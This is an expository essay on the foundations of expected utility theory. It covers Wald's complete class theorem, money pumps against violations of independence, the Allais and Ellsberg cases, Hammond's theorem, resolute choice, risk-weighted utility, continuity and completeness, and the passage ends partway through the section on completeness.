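Alice's fruit trades involved no uncertainty, yet they left her with three fewer apples and no more oranges. Anyone who avoids this kind of waste must trade at consistent rates, and the same reasoning produces probabilities when applied to possible states of the world instead of fruit. The general result is Wald's complete class theorem. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky calls it "the real argument" for weighting utilities by probabilities, though he admits he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration.

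### Exchange rates from avoiding waste

Alice bought two oranges for 4 apples each, then sold one for 2 apples and another for 3. If the most apples she gives for an orange is more than the fewest she accepts for one, she can cancel an equal part of an orange from each of those two trades and end up with more apples and just as many oranges. Otherwise, any exchange rate between those two amounts fits all her trades. So if trades can be split, she avoids waste exactly when some exchange rate fits all of them.

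With more kinds of fruit, each kind has its own rate. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an orange is worth 2 apples to Alice, a plum half an apple, and a strawberry a tenth of an apple. These rates explain why she would give 4 strawberries for a plum but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple.

Robert, the hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend on saving lives. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100 lives, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert paid for the transplant while patients were still waiting for dialysis machines, he could save thirty people instead of one by spending the million dollars on ten machines. Once no such move is possible, the most expensive life he pays for costs no more than the least expensive life he passes up, and a price per life between the two describes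 all his choices. He need not care about money at all, since the price only reflects what each dollar could have done elsewhere.

When options cannot be split, the claim about prices is accurate only if they are small compared with the budget. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and can save either 8 people for $4 million or 15 people for $5 million. The second option costs only about $333,000 per life, but he can't afford it, so he takes the first at $500,000 per life. No single price per life explains both taking the first option and passing up the second, even though he has wasted nothing.

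Robert may also think that some lives count for more than others. Suppose he moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight old people to one that saves two children. Then, on each of two other occasions, he gives up saving one child to save two old people. Overall, he saves the same number of children and four fewer old people. The first decision makes sense only if a child counts for at least four old people, and the others only if a child counts for at most two.

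### States of the world as goods

Suppose a stallholder must order her stock tonight without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow. We can treat her utility if it rains and her utility if it stays dry as two goods, although she will receive only one.

She changes her order, gaining 1 unit of utility if it rains but losing 3 if it stays dry. She then changes it again, losing 1 if it rains but gaining 2 if it stays dry. Together, the changes leave her 1 unit worse off in dry weather and make no difference in rain. The first was worth making only if rain is at least three times as likely as dry weather, and the second only if it is at most twice as likely. So an exchange rate between states plays the same role as a ratio of probabilities. If she will give up at most 3 units in dry weather for 1 in rain, we can describe her as giving rain a probability of 0.75.

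Now suppose she can order only one kind of stock:

| Stock | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |

Neither umbrellas nor ice cream dominates newspapers, because each does worse in one kind of weather. But she could toss a fair coin and order umbrellas on heads and ice cream on tails. Her expected utility would then be 5 whether it rains or stays dry, so this mixed policy dominates newspapers.

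Newspapers are also never the best choice for someone who maximises expected utility. If the probability of rain is p, umbrellas have an expected utility of 10p and ice cream has 10(1 − p). At least one of these is always 5 or more, whereas newspapers always give 4.

If newspapers are worth 6 in either kind of weather, they beat the coin toss. They also have the highest expected utility when the probability of rain, p, is from 0.4 to 0.6, because 10p and 10(1 − p) are then both at most 6.

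### Stating and proving the theorem

Wald's theorem shows that the two tests always match when there are finitely many states and finitely many basic policies, and the agent can also choose any mixture of those policies. Under these conditions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some *prior* that gives every state a probability above zero. A prior is a probability distribution over the states, held before any evidence comes in.

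Statisticians call undominated policies *admissible* and usually work with expected losses, which they call risk, instead of utilities. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered all the procedures that minimise expected risk for some prior. He showed, under what he called weak conditions, that for any other procedure, one of these has a risk at least as low whatever the truth is. A *complete class* is a set of procedures such that every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, cite an earlier book for the exact result for finite problems, including the requirement that the prior be positive everywhere.

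One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a policy maximises expected utility for a prior that is positive on every state, but some rival dominates it. The rival does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Since that state has positive probability, the rival has higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy maximises it.

For the other direction, we draw a graph with utility in rain on the horizontal axis and utility in dry weather on the vertical axis, so that each policy is a point. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them. With newspapers worth 6, the stallholder can therefore reach any point in the triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6).

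Any point that dominated (6, 6) would lie above it, to its right, or both. These points fill a quarter of the plane, and the triangle does not enter it. Neither the triangle nor the quarter-plane has dents, so we can draw a straight line through (6, 6) that separates them. The general result is called the *separating hyperplane theorem*. *Complete Class*, an online essay, gives this proof for any finite number of states, where a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

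The separating line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quarter-plane. We can therefore write its equation as

a × (utility in rain) + b × (utility in dry weather) = c,

where neither a nor b is negative. We can also rescale the equation so that a and b add up to 1. These two numbers are the prior, and the left-hand side is the expected utility of a policy. The whole triangle lies on or below the line, so no available policy has a higher expected utility than newspapers.

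For example, the line through (6, 6) with equal weights on the two states has c = 6, while the other two corners have expected utilities of 5. We can tilt the line one way until it runs along the edge to (10, 0), which gives rain a weight of 0.6, or the other way until it reaches (0, 10), which gives rain a weight of 0.4. The weight on rain can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range we found by algebra.

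We still have to show that neither weight needs to be zero. A weight of zero on rain would make the line horizontal. An undominated policy on such a line must be at the right-hand end of the top of the shape, because otherwise the stallholder could do better in rain without doing worse when it doesn't rain. A shape with finitely many corners has a corner there, and the next edge leaves it at a definite angle. We can therefore tilt the line slightly without cutting into the shape, which gives rain a small positive weight. The same argument works for a vertical line.

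*On Experiments* (2025) describes choosing an admissible procedure as equivalent to choosing a prior and optimising for it. This is a little too strong, because admissible procedures and priors don't match one-to-one. Newspapers are optimal under many priors. An even mixture of newspapers and umbrellas, which gives (8, 3), is optimal only under a prior of 0.6, but that prior makes umbrellas, newspapers and every mixture of the two equally good, so it gives no reason to pick this mixture over the others.

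### Responding to evidence

So far, the stallholder has had no evidence about the weather. Suppose she now chooses only between umbrellas and ice cream, and first hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. If she follows it, her expected utility is 8 whether it rains or stays dry. If she does the opposite, her expected utility is 2 in both cases, so that policy is dominated.

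Following the forecast is optimal for any prior probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8. With a prior of 0.7, the probability of rain and a dry forecast is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of dry weather and a dry forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Ordering umbrellas after a dry forecast therefore contributes 1.4 to her expected utility, while ordering ice cream contributes 2.4. Bayes's rule divides both probabilities by their total, 0.38, so her updated probability of rain is about 0.37. Dividing both by the same number does not change which stock is better. She can therefore find the best overall policy by waiting for the forecast, updating her prior, and choosing the stock with the higher expected utility.

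This is how the theorem yields Bayesian updating as well as a prior. It doesn't need Lewis's bookmaker, because the penalty is a worse result in the decision the stallholder already faces. *Complete Class* describes this as an advantage over Dutch books and money pumps, since we can show the agent the mistake by offering a better policy instead of exploiting them.

The test applies to a whole policy, though, so a single record of someone's actions can be misleading. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) describe a chief executive who can invest 1 unit in a project and then either pull out or invest another. The finished project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. An executive who invests and then pulls out loses 1 unit in either state, while not investing would have lost nothing. But the executive may have invested because of good news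 and pulled out because of bad news that came later.

This explanation has limits, because an executive who always expected to pull out should never have started. Finishing the project under good conditions gains 2 units and pulling out loses 1, so starting is worthwhile only if the chance of pulling out is at most two-thirds. De Oliveira and Lamba show that if more than two-thirds of a large group of identical firms invest and then pull out, we can reject the hypothesis that they are maximising expected utility.

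### Where the result weakens

Without mixing, the theorem would fail, because newspapers worth 4 would be undominated even though no prior makes them the best choice. Another example from de Oliveira and Lamba shows how much mixing matters. A firm bets on one of two technologies, and the right bet pays 5 while the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait for more information, but waiting multiplies its eventual payoff by some number δ below 1.

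Either immediate bet guarantees at least 3, so both are better than waiting if even the best result of waiting, 5δ, is below 3. This rules out waiting when δ is below 0.6. Tossing a coin between the two bets gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology wins, so waiting is also ruled out whenever δ is below 0.8. At 0.8 or above, waiting is optimal for a firm that thinks the technologies equally likely to win and expects to learn which one will.

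The requirement of a positive prior can also fail when there are infinitely many basic policies. A reader of *Complete Class* gave an example that uses the Brier penalty. Suppose a forecaster must report a probability r that a coin will land heads. The penalty is (1 − r)² if it lands heads and r² if it lands tails. Reporting zero is undominated, because it is the only report with no penalty on tails. But anyone who gives heads a positive probability would expect a lower penalty from reporting that probability.

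On a graph of the forecaster's results, the best available points form a curve instead of a series of straight edges. The curve is almost flat near a report of zero. Raising the report from 0 to 0.01 reduces the penalty on heads by 0.0199 and increases the penalty on tails by only 0.0001, so the change is worthwhile unless tails is at least 199 times as likely as heads. For a report of 0.001, the ratio is 1,999 to 1. At zero, the line that touches the curve is horizontal, and we can't tilt it without cutting into the available points. A report of zero is therefore optimal only under a prior that gives heads a probability of zero.

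If we allow priors that assign zero probability to some states, the other half of the theorem fails, because a policy can maximise expected utility and still be dominated. For example, a stallholder who is certain of rain might choose between umbrellas, worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and a better range of stock, worth 10 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. Both maximise her expected utility, although the second dominates the first.

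When there are infinitely many states, the standard proofs also assume that the available policies include the limits of sequences of policies and that payoffs vary smoothly enough. Duanmu and colleagues explain that without such conditions, some undominated policies do not maximise expected utility for any ordinary prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for more general problems, in which an undominated policy either maximises expected utility for some prior or is a limit of policies that do.

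Duanmu and colleagues restore the link by allowing *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In the forecasting example, let the probability of heads be ε. Reporting r instead of zero changes the expected penalty by r² − 2εr, which is positive when r > 2ε. If ε is infinitesimal, this holds for every ordinary positive r, so zero is the best ordinary report. Duanmu and colleagues prove that, if policies can be mixed, every undominated policy is optimal in this sense for a prior that gives each state at least an infinitesimal probability.

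### What the theorem takes for granted

As Arbital acknowledges in its summary, Wald's theorem starts with a quantitative utility function. Each policy must have a number for its value in each state, so the agent's preferences within each state must already be complete and transitive. An agent with a preferential gap between umbrellas and ice cream in the rain is outside the theorem from the start. (Whether rational agents can have such gaps is the subject of a later section.)

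The theorem also assumes that a mixed policy is worth the average of its possible results. The stallholder who tosses a coin gets either 10 units or nothing, never the average of 5. If it rains and the coin lands tails, she would have been better off with newspapers. The coin toss dominates newspapers only because we have already replaced these results with their expected utility. So the theorem extends expected utility from coins with known chances to states with unknown ones, rather than deriving all of it from avoiding waste.

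*Complete Class* sketches a way to assume less. It includes the result of the coin toss in the description of the state and uses another theorem to construct the utilities. With the coin toss included, there are four states. The coin toss gives 10 in two of them and nothing in the other two, while newspapers give 4 in all four, so neither policy now dominates the other. To prefer the coin toss, the stallholder still needs a rule for weighing the gain if the coin lands heads against the loss if it lands tails. The construction therefore needs further assumptions about her preferences over coin tosses.

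The weights in the theorem can also represent how much each person's interests count, instead of beliefs. *Complete Class* notes that the same proof works if we replace the states with people. Suppose a group chooses a policy, and no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. The policy then maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. The weights must all be positive, but they can differ between members. This result is similar to one by the economist John Harsanyi.

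The stallholder's weights are also ambiguous because, as with Savage's theorem, caring more about what happens in rain has the same effect as thinking rain more likely. If we double all her utilities in rain, the same policies are undominated, but the priors on rain that fit newspapers range from 0.25 to about 0.43 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Almost any prior passes

In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) shows that even someone who follows Wald's *minmax* rule, which aims for the best worst case, can be viewed as maximising expected utility. If newspapers are worth 4, a stallholder who uses this rule would toss the coin between umbrellas and ice cream, because the toss has a worst expected result of 5. Tossing the coin is also optimal for a prior of 0.5, although she may have no opinion about the weather.

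But she must apply the rule to her whole policy. Suppose she runs two stalls. At the first, she can have 2 units for certain or a gamble worth 10 in rain and 1 in dry weather. At the second, she has the same choice, except that the gamble is worth 1 in rain and 10 in dry weather. If she considers each stall separately, she chooses the certain 2 units both times and gets a total of 4, when the two gambles together would have given her 11 in either kind of weather. No single probability of rain fits both choices, because the first requires a probability of at most 1/9 and the second requires at least 8/9. The theorem rules out this kind of conflict between decisions.

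The theorem does not rule out any bad priors. If the stallholder works in a desert and orders umbrellas every day, her policy is undominated, because nothing else gives her 10 units if it rains. This holds even if her own credence in rain is only 1%, so that umbrellas have an expected utility of 0.1 and ice cream 9.9. The theorem guarantees that *some* prior fits an undominated policy, but that prior need not match the agent's credences, let alone the evidence. Justifying why agents should maximise expected utility by their own credences therefore requires another argument.

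Adding more states makes the test even easier to pass. Suppose we add a state in which a millionaire will pay the stallholder 100 units if she throws her stock in the river, and nothing otherwise. Throwing it in the river is then undominated, because it is the best policy in that state. A prior of 0.1 on that state is enough to make it optimal, because its expected utility is then at least 10 and no other policy's can be more than 9.

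Evidence can correct a bad prior if the agent knows how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the stallholder starts with a probability of 0.999 for rain, and several independent forecasters are each right 80% of the time. Each forecast of dry weather divides her odds on rain by four. Five such forecasts reduce the odds from 999:1 to slightly below even, so she switches to ice cream.

But the reliability of the forecasts is itself a probability, so an argument for using probabilities should not assume it. *Complete Class* removes this assumption by making each state specify both the weather and the forecast. The stallholder can then have any prior over the four combinations, including one on which forecasts are usually wrong. Doing the opposite of the forecast is no longer dominated, because it is the best policy in the two states where the forecast is wrong.

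## Independence and continuity: how preferences over gambles are tied together

Wald's theorem treats a coin toss between two policies as worth the average of their results. This is justified only if the agent satisfies the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into two options never changes which one the agent prefers. Many people's preferences violate this axiom, and some philosophers think there is nothing wrong with that.

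### The Allais case

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adapts it into two choices:

- a sure $1 million, or a 90% chance of $5 million
- a 50% chance of $1 million, or a 45% chance of $5 million

A gamble that fails pays nothing. Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 45% gamble in the second.

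No utility function fits both choices. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be z, m and f. The first choice requires

m > 0.9f + 0.1z,

and the second requires

0.45f + 0.55z > 0.5m + 0.5z.

If we subtract 0.5z from both sides of the second line and double the result, we get 0.9f + 0.1z > m, which contradicts the first line. The contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are, so we can't remove it by assuming that the fifth million matters less than the first. If z is 0, the first choice makes sense only if the extra $4 million adds less than one-ninth of the utility of the first million, and the second only if it adds more.

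Independence applies here because the second choice is the first with the same 50% chance of nothing mixed into both options. Suppose you flip a fair coin and get nothing on heads. If tails gives you a sure $1 million, you have a 50% chance of $1 million. If tails gives you a 90% chance of $5 million, you have a 45% chance of $5 million.

Savage himself made the choices that violate the axiom when he first met Allais's example. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) recounts that he then decided he had made a mistake. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. In the same way, a drop from 50% to 45% looks trifling beside a drop from certainty to 90%, although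 the sacrifice is the same if the coin lands tails.

Other people think it over and stand by their choices. To show that they are making a mistake, we need a penalty.

### Paying two pennies for nothing

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the penalty with a switch, whose two positions we can call "safe" and "risky". In a minute, someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets the sure million if the switch is at safe, or the 90% gamble if it is at risky. The switch starts at safe, and moving it costs a penny.

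Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million. They would rather have a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. The coin lands tails. The player now prefers the sure million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have spent two pennies, and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, they would have wasted one penny.

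In *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong calls this a *weak* money pump. The coin toss uses up the gamble, so the exploiter needs a new one each time, whereas the waiter can start again at once with a diner who has cyclic preferences, because that diner ends up with the original slice.

Armstrong also shows that people who satisfy independence are safe from weak pumps. If they exchange one gamble for a better one before a draw, at least one result of the draw will leave them with something better than they would have had, and they will not trade it back. A player who satisfies the axiom and pays to move the switch to risky must also prefer the 90% gamble to the sure million, so after tails they leave the switch alone.

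A naive player spends both pennies. A sophisticated player foresees that they would move the switch back after tails, so the first penny would buy them nothing, and they keep it. As Armstrong notes, agents who look ahead can behave in these situations as if they satisfied independence.

### Paying a fee in advance

Foresight does not protect the player in a different set-up, Gustafsson's money pump for independence. We can restate it with the same switch, now starting at risky. The player may move the switch to safe for free after the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to glue it in place for $100.

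A sophisticated player again reasons backwards. After tails they would prefer the sure million, so an unglued switch would end up at safe. Refusing the glue therefore gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, while buying it for $100 gives them a 45% chance of $5 million. They prefer the 45% gamble, presumably by more than $100, so they buy the glue.

They could have had the same gamble for free by refusing the glue and then leaving the switch alone. That would have left them $100 richer, however the coin landed and the gamble turned out.

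As with the Upfront Money Pump, Gustafsson blames the preferences rather than the payment, since a person who satisfied independence would have no use for the glue.

So far, the pump works only against people whose preferences reverse. Someone might instead prefer the sure million to the 90% gamble but be indifferent between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Gustafsson turns this into a reversal by slightly reducing the $1 million prize. Suppose the person would still prefer a sure $999,000 to the 90% gamble. A 50% chance of $999,000 is worse than a 50% chance of $1 million, on the plausible principle that an equal chance of a smaller prize is worse. By transitivity, it is also worse than the 45% gamble, so the pump applies to these new preferences. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule out preferential gaps between the gambles.

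His approach also covers an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes out than if a black one does, because they know that the chance of red is one-third. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that the first has a chance of two-thirds. The second pair just adds yellow as a winning color to each bet in the first pair, so the preference should not change.

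Suppose someone with these preferences holds a ticket that becomes a bet on "red or yellow" if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. After the toss, they would pay two cents to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or black for red. But whichever colour is drawn, the original ticket wins on exactly one side of the coin, and so does the ticket with both swaps. Viewed from before the toss, the swaps cost two cents and don't improve the chance of winning. A person who foresees them will pay the exploiter one cent not to offer them, though they could keep the original ticket for free by refusing every offer. As with the diner's covered dish, even someone who dislikes risk has reason to make this payment.

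### Hammond's theorem

These pumps are instances of a general conflict, which the economist Peter Hammond described in a theorem. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered every finite decision tree that one can build from choices and chance events. We can restate the part that concerns independence with three conditions on how an agent behaves in these trees:

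1. The agent judges plans only by the lotteries they lead to.
2. The agent keeps to the plan that they judge best.
3. The agent satisfies decision-tree separability, so at each later point they choose as if the decision had started there.

An agent who meets all three conditions must satisfy independence. To see why, suppose the player can set the switch for free after the coin lands tails. The plan "safe on tails" gives a 50% chance of $1 million, and "risky on tails" gives a 45% chance of $5 million. They prefer the second lottery, so by the first two conditions they will choose risky on tails. But by the third condition, their choice after tails is between a sure million and the 90% gamble, so they will choose safe. To avoid the contradiction, they must rank the two prizes on tails in the same order as the two lotteries before the toss. The same argument works for any prizes and any positive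 probability of tails.

Hammond (2022) calls a consequence *predictably regrettable* if the agent should have seen beforehand that choosing it was a mistake. Losing a gamble that was worth taking does not count. He proves that an agent can use their preferences to avoid all such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a similar condition for events without known probabilities. Completeness follows almost immediately, because Hammond defines preference in terms of regret and assumes that every set of options contains at least one that the agent would not regret.

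Someone with Allais's preferences must break one of the three conditions. A naive player abandons the best plan. A sophisticated player gives up on the best plan from the start and settles for the best one they expect to carry out. A resolute player violates separability by leaving the switch at risky even though, in a fresh choice, they would take the million. The two set-ups affect these players differently:

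| Player | Switch starts at safe; each move costs a penny | Switch starts at risky; glue costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Moves it, then moves it back after tails; wastes one or two pennies | Refuses the glue, then moves the switch after tails; 50% chance of $1 million, at no cost |
| Sophisticated | Leaves it alone; 50% chance of $1 million, at no cost | Buys the glue; 45% chance of $5 million, less $100 |
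| Resolute | Moves it once; 45% chance of $5 million, less a penny | Refuses the glue and leaves the switch; 45% chance of $5 million, at no cost |

Only the resolute player avoids waste in both.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. The economist Mark Machina defended a similar position by arguing that the risks people have already run can still matter to them. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. After the toss, the child who lost asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother prefers tossing to handing the treat over. The mother refuses because that child has already had a fair chance.

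Her answer seems right. The mother cares about fairness, so a treat won in a fair toss is arguably a different outcome from a treat handed over without a toss. If so, her preferences don't violate independence. But the player at the switch can't use this defence if they care only about money.

Resoluteness is nevertheless more attractive here than it was for the diner with cyclic preferences. That diner could escape the Upfront pump by resolving to keep the onion slice, but they would rather have mushroom, so they had no best plan to stick to. The Allais player can rank all the plans from best to worst and only has to carry out the best one.

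Gustafsson objects that a resolute player must choose against their own preference. After tails they prefer the sure million, and that preference is supposed to take account of everything they care about. McClennen's side can reply that leaving the switch at risky is part of a plan that gave them a 45% chance of $5 million, which they prefer to a 50% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason before the toss, but after tails the alternative to the 90% gamble is now $1 million for certain.

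Gustafsson also rejects other ways a resolute player could avoid choosing against their preference. If adopting the plan changes the player's preferences, so that they now want the gamble, then they escape the pump only by giving up their original preferences, and the argument's conclusion was that they should give them up. If the plan makes them unable to move the switch, it gives them a free way to bind themselves, which the original problem didn't include. The player might instead come to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because merely having made a plan gives them no reason to follow it once their reasons for making it no longer apply.

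A defender of the Allais player can answer with a dilemma about what the player values. If the player values the overall pattern of risk in itself, moving the switch after tails gets them something they want, and it is hard to show that their choices defeat their own aims. If they care only about the money, their rankings of gambles are just a guide to getting it. The ranking they made before the toss already took tails into account, so it is unclear why a new ranking should take precedence over it. Gustafsson would say that only the new ranking compares options the player still has, but that reply relies on separability again.

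Giving up separability creates a problem unrelated to exploitation. Suppose the player wakes up beside the switch and can't remember whether there was a coin toss. If there was, and they had planned to gamble, they should leave the switch at risky. If they are just being offered a choice, they should move it to safe. The available options are the same in both cases, yet the player can't choose without knowing their own history. It is also unclear how far back that history goes, because almost any choice could be the final stage of an earlier gamble, such as the one that determined which country they were born in.

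This makes separability appealing, but it doesn't prove that rationality requires it. The money pump shows only that people with Allais's preferences must either waste money in some possible situations or let past risks affect their present choices.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory on which the Allais preferences are rational. Besides probabilities and utilities, the theory includes how much weight the agent gives to improvements that they will get only with some probability. The mathematics comes from rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 to describe how people actually choose.

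To calculate the risk-weighted value of a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. We then go through the better outcomes in order, adding each increase in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, uncertain improvements count for less, and the agent is cautious.

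Suppose the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 4 and 5, and a chance p gets the weight r(p) = p/(3 − 2p). A 90% chance then gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75, a 50% chance gets 0.25, and a 45% chance gets about 0.214.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $1 million | 4 | 4 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 4.5 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |
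| 45% chance of $5 million | 2.25 | 0.214 × 5 ≈ 1.07 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would gamble both times. Buchak's agent has the same probabilities and utilities but gives extra weight to what they are guaranteed, so they take the sure million and then the 45% gamble, as most people do.

Whether halving the chances can change the agent's preference depends on r. The simpler function r(p) = p² is also cautious, but halving any chance divides its weight by four, so halving both chances can't change the preference. With the same utilities, the 90% gamble has a value of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, and the agent gambles both times. This function does fit Allais's original example, in which the first choice is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The agent prefers the sure million, because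 its value is 4 and the gamble's is 0.99² × 4 + 0.1² × 1 ≈ 3.93. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million, with a value of about 0.048, and a 10% chance of $5 million, with a value of 0.05, so the agent prefers the chance of $5 million.

Buchak's agent violates independence, so the pump applies to them too. If they are sophisticated, they will pay up to about 0.07 units of utility for the glue, nearly 2% of what the first million is worth to them. If they are resolute, they pay nothing but must defend resoluteness.

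The theory's advice also depends on which choices the agent considers together. Suppose a foundation wants to maximise the total utility of 1,000 strangers and can give each of them either a sure million or an independent 90% gamble. If it considers the strangers one at a time, using the values in the table, it should give each of them the sure million, for a total utility of 4,000. But the total from 1,000 independent gambles averages 4,500 and is almost certain to be above 4,300. Because the improvement is almost certain, the foundation hardly needs to discount it and should choose the gambles. For an agent who faces many independent risks whose results add up, risk-weighted choice over the whole set is therefore close to maximising expected utility.

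### Agents that maximise growth

Critics of independence sometimes compare it with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other four before finding consistent geometries without it. In an online debate in March 2026, critics argued that Hammond's theorem likewise allows other kinds of rational agent, because independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps. They are right about resolute agents. They first made the same claim about sophisticated agents, but then conceded that such agents can end up paying for something they could have had for free, like the player who buys the glue.

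The critics' main example of a resolute agent came from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Your expected wealth rises by 5% with each toss. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing, you will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Peters's agent judges the gamble by the long-run growth rate of their wealth, and so refuses to play.

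However, this agent may still satisfy independence. When gains and losses multiply wealth, maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is then the agent's utility function, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms as long as it cannot lose everything.

The critics replied that the agent's utility function depends on the situation. When each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum, maximising growth requires the agent to value money linearly rather than logarithmically. But independence constrains how someone ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and the same ranking can lead to different behaviour for different bets. For example, someone who always maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth will treat small additive bets almost linearly, because the logarithm is nearly straight over a short range.

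This agent also would not make the usual choices in the Allais case. Suppose they have $100,000. The sure million would multiply their wealth by 11, which adds 2.40 to its natural logarithm. The other option has a 90% chance of multiplying it by 51, which adds 0.9 × 3.93 = 3.54 on average. They would therefore take both the 90% gamble and the 45% gamble. They would prefer the sure million only if they started with about 50 cents or less.

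### Continuity

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent who maximises expected logarithmic wealth refuses any risk of losing everything, however small. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome be worth taking for some improvement.

Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the second bar. This person always chooses the option with the higher chance of survival, and uses the expected number of candy bars only to break ties. Such preferences are called *lexicographic*, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. They are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but no single utility function represents them.

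Suppose this person has two candy bars and faces a small risk of sudden death. They would rather lose ten cents than the second bar, and would rather lose the second bar than run the risk. An exploiter can therefore pump money from them by charging ten cents to remove the risk, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

But the risk never reaches zero, so the person always gets something they value for their money. This is why Gustafsson claims only an "almost" money pump. Instead of the principle that one should not pay for what one could keep for free, he has to use a new one that forbids paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in one's chances. He admits that the new principle may be less plausible.

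The same principle applies to someone who would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of some supreme good. This might be sensible if the good is infinitely valuable, but Gustafsson answers that the person should then be willing to pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance, which he finds fanatical. That may be so, but his objection is to how much the person values the good. It doesn't show that they got less of what they wanted than they could have.

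Hammond's conditions on behaviour in decision trees don't rule out lexicographic preferences either, so he adds continuity as a separate assumption. He mentions that these preferences may be relevant to ethical debates about competing claims, such as whether relieving enough minor ailments could matter more than saving a life.

Lexicographic preferences are harder to live by than they sound. Walking to the shop for candy slightly raises one's risk of death, so the person in Gustafsson's example would have to stay at home. Candy would almost never affect their choices, because two options rarely carry exactly the same chance of survival. A commenter on *Money pumping* adds that a continuous theory can nearly always match a discontinuous one. If the person valued their life at a billion candy bars, they would behave differently only when a choice changed their risk of death by less than about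 one in a billion for each bar at stake.

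## Completeness: must every pair of options be comparable?

The completeness axiom requires everyone to be able to rank every pair of options. Someone who refuses any risk of death for a second candy bar can still do this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves strongly doubted that the axiom was a suitable idealisation of real people, and *Choices without preferences* (2025) calls it neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible.

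### The small-improvement test

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. To find out whether you are indifferent, we can add a dollar to the egg. If the choice were between two pots of ten dollar bills, an eleventh bill in one pot would settle it. But a dollar is unlikely to sway someone who can't decide between the egg and the album. If it doesn't, they have a preferential gap. (A million dollars might still sway them, so a gap need not survive every improvement.)

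Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. You prefer A+ to A, but you don't prefer A+ to B. If you were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require you to prefer A+ to B, so you are not indifferent between A and B.

This reasoning assumes transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the reasoning gives us no reason to reject completeness unless we already have a reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. Someone who trusts completeness more could conclude instead that you are indifferent in both comparisons and that your preferences are intransitive, like those of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste.

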